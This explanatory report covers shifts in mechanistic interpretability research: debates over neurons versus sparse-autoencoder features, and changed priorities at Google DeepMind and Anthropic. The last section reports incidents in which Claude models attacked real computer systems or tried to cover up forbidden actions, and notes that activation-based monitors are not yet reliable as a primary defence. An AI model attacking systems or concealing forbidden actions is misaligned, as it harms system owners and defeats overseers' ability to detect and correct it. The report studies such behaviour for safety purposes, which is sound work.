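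Neurons may also turn out to be better parts to study than dictionary features. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks on the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. If so, researchers would have less need for a separate dictionary and could work with units that belong to the language model itself. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that collects the reactions, calls this an important update but says that some admirers overstated it. Researchers who labelled a neuron with one clear meaning would still have to find out what it does and how it works with others.

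People outside the field seem to have expected more from features than most researchers promised. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 essay by a non-specialist, recalls early hopes that larger catalogues of features would let philosophers discover the foundations of thought and let safety researchers trace moral reasoning. It also describes the disappointment when features that had seemed precise proved vague. A feature for "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. These readers had accepted labels as explanations, and later thought less of the evidence.

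### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the teams that did most to develop sparse autoencoders have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Each project now starts with a practical AI safety goal and a measurable task that stands in for it, and researchers try the simplest method first.

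Their reasons include criticism of their own work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how well these reconstructed activations with few active features. They now consider this a serious tactical mistake, because they could not say what a slightly lower reconstruction error allowed anyone to do. In the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", they feel they learned little about whether autoencoders could explain any activation in an interpretable way. They learned much more from practical tasks, including the disappointing comparisons with linear probes.

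Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Under their new standard, a method succeeds if it helps with the task, whether or not it explains the model. They do not claim that a partial understanding is a full one, or that others should stop trying for more.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a task is informative only if the method has found something that also matters outside that task. They cite the probes built from autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data and worse on new data. They think nobody had established which features should carry over to new data. Researchers can't learn this in advance from usefulness alone, and safety work often concerns situations that nobody has been able to test. A commenter on the announcement had a different worry, that planning research around its expected impact discourages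 the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing, at other levels of detail, how models think. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and translating activations into text has been more tractable.

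Another reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on tools that translate activations, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it raises the alarm at the right times. But the team has also investigated incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. A translated activation can help show what the model was "thinking". To establish what drove the decision, investigators have to show that the model would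 have acted differently without that factor, which requires the same kind of causal evidence as the early work on circuits.
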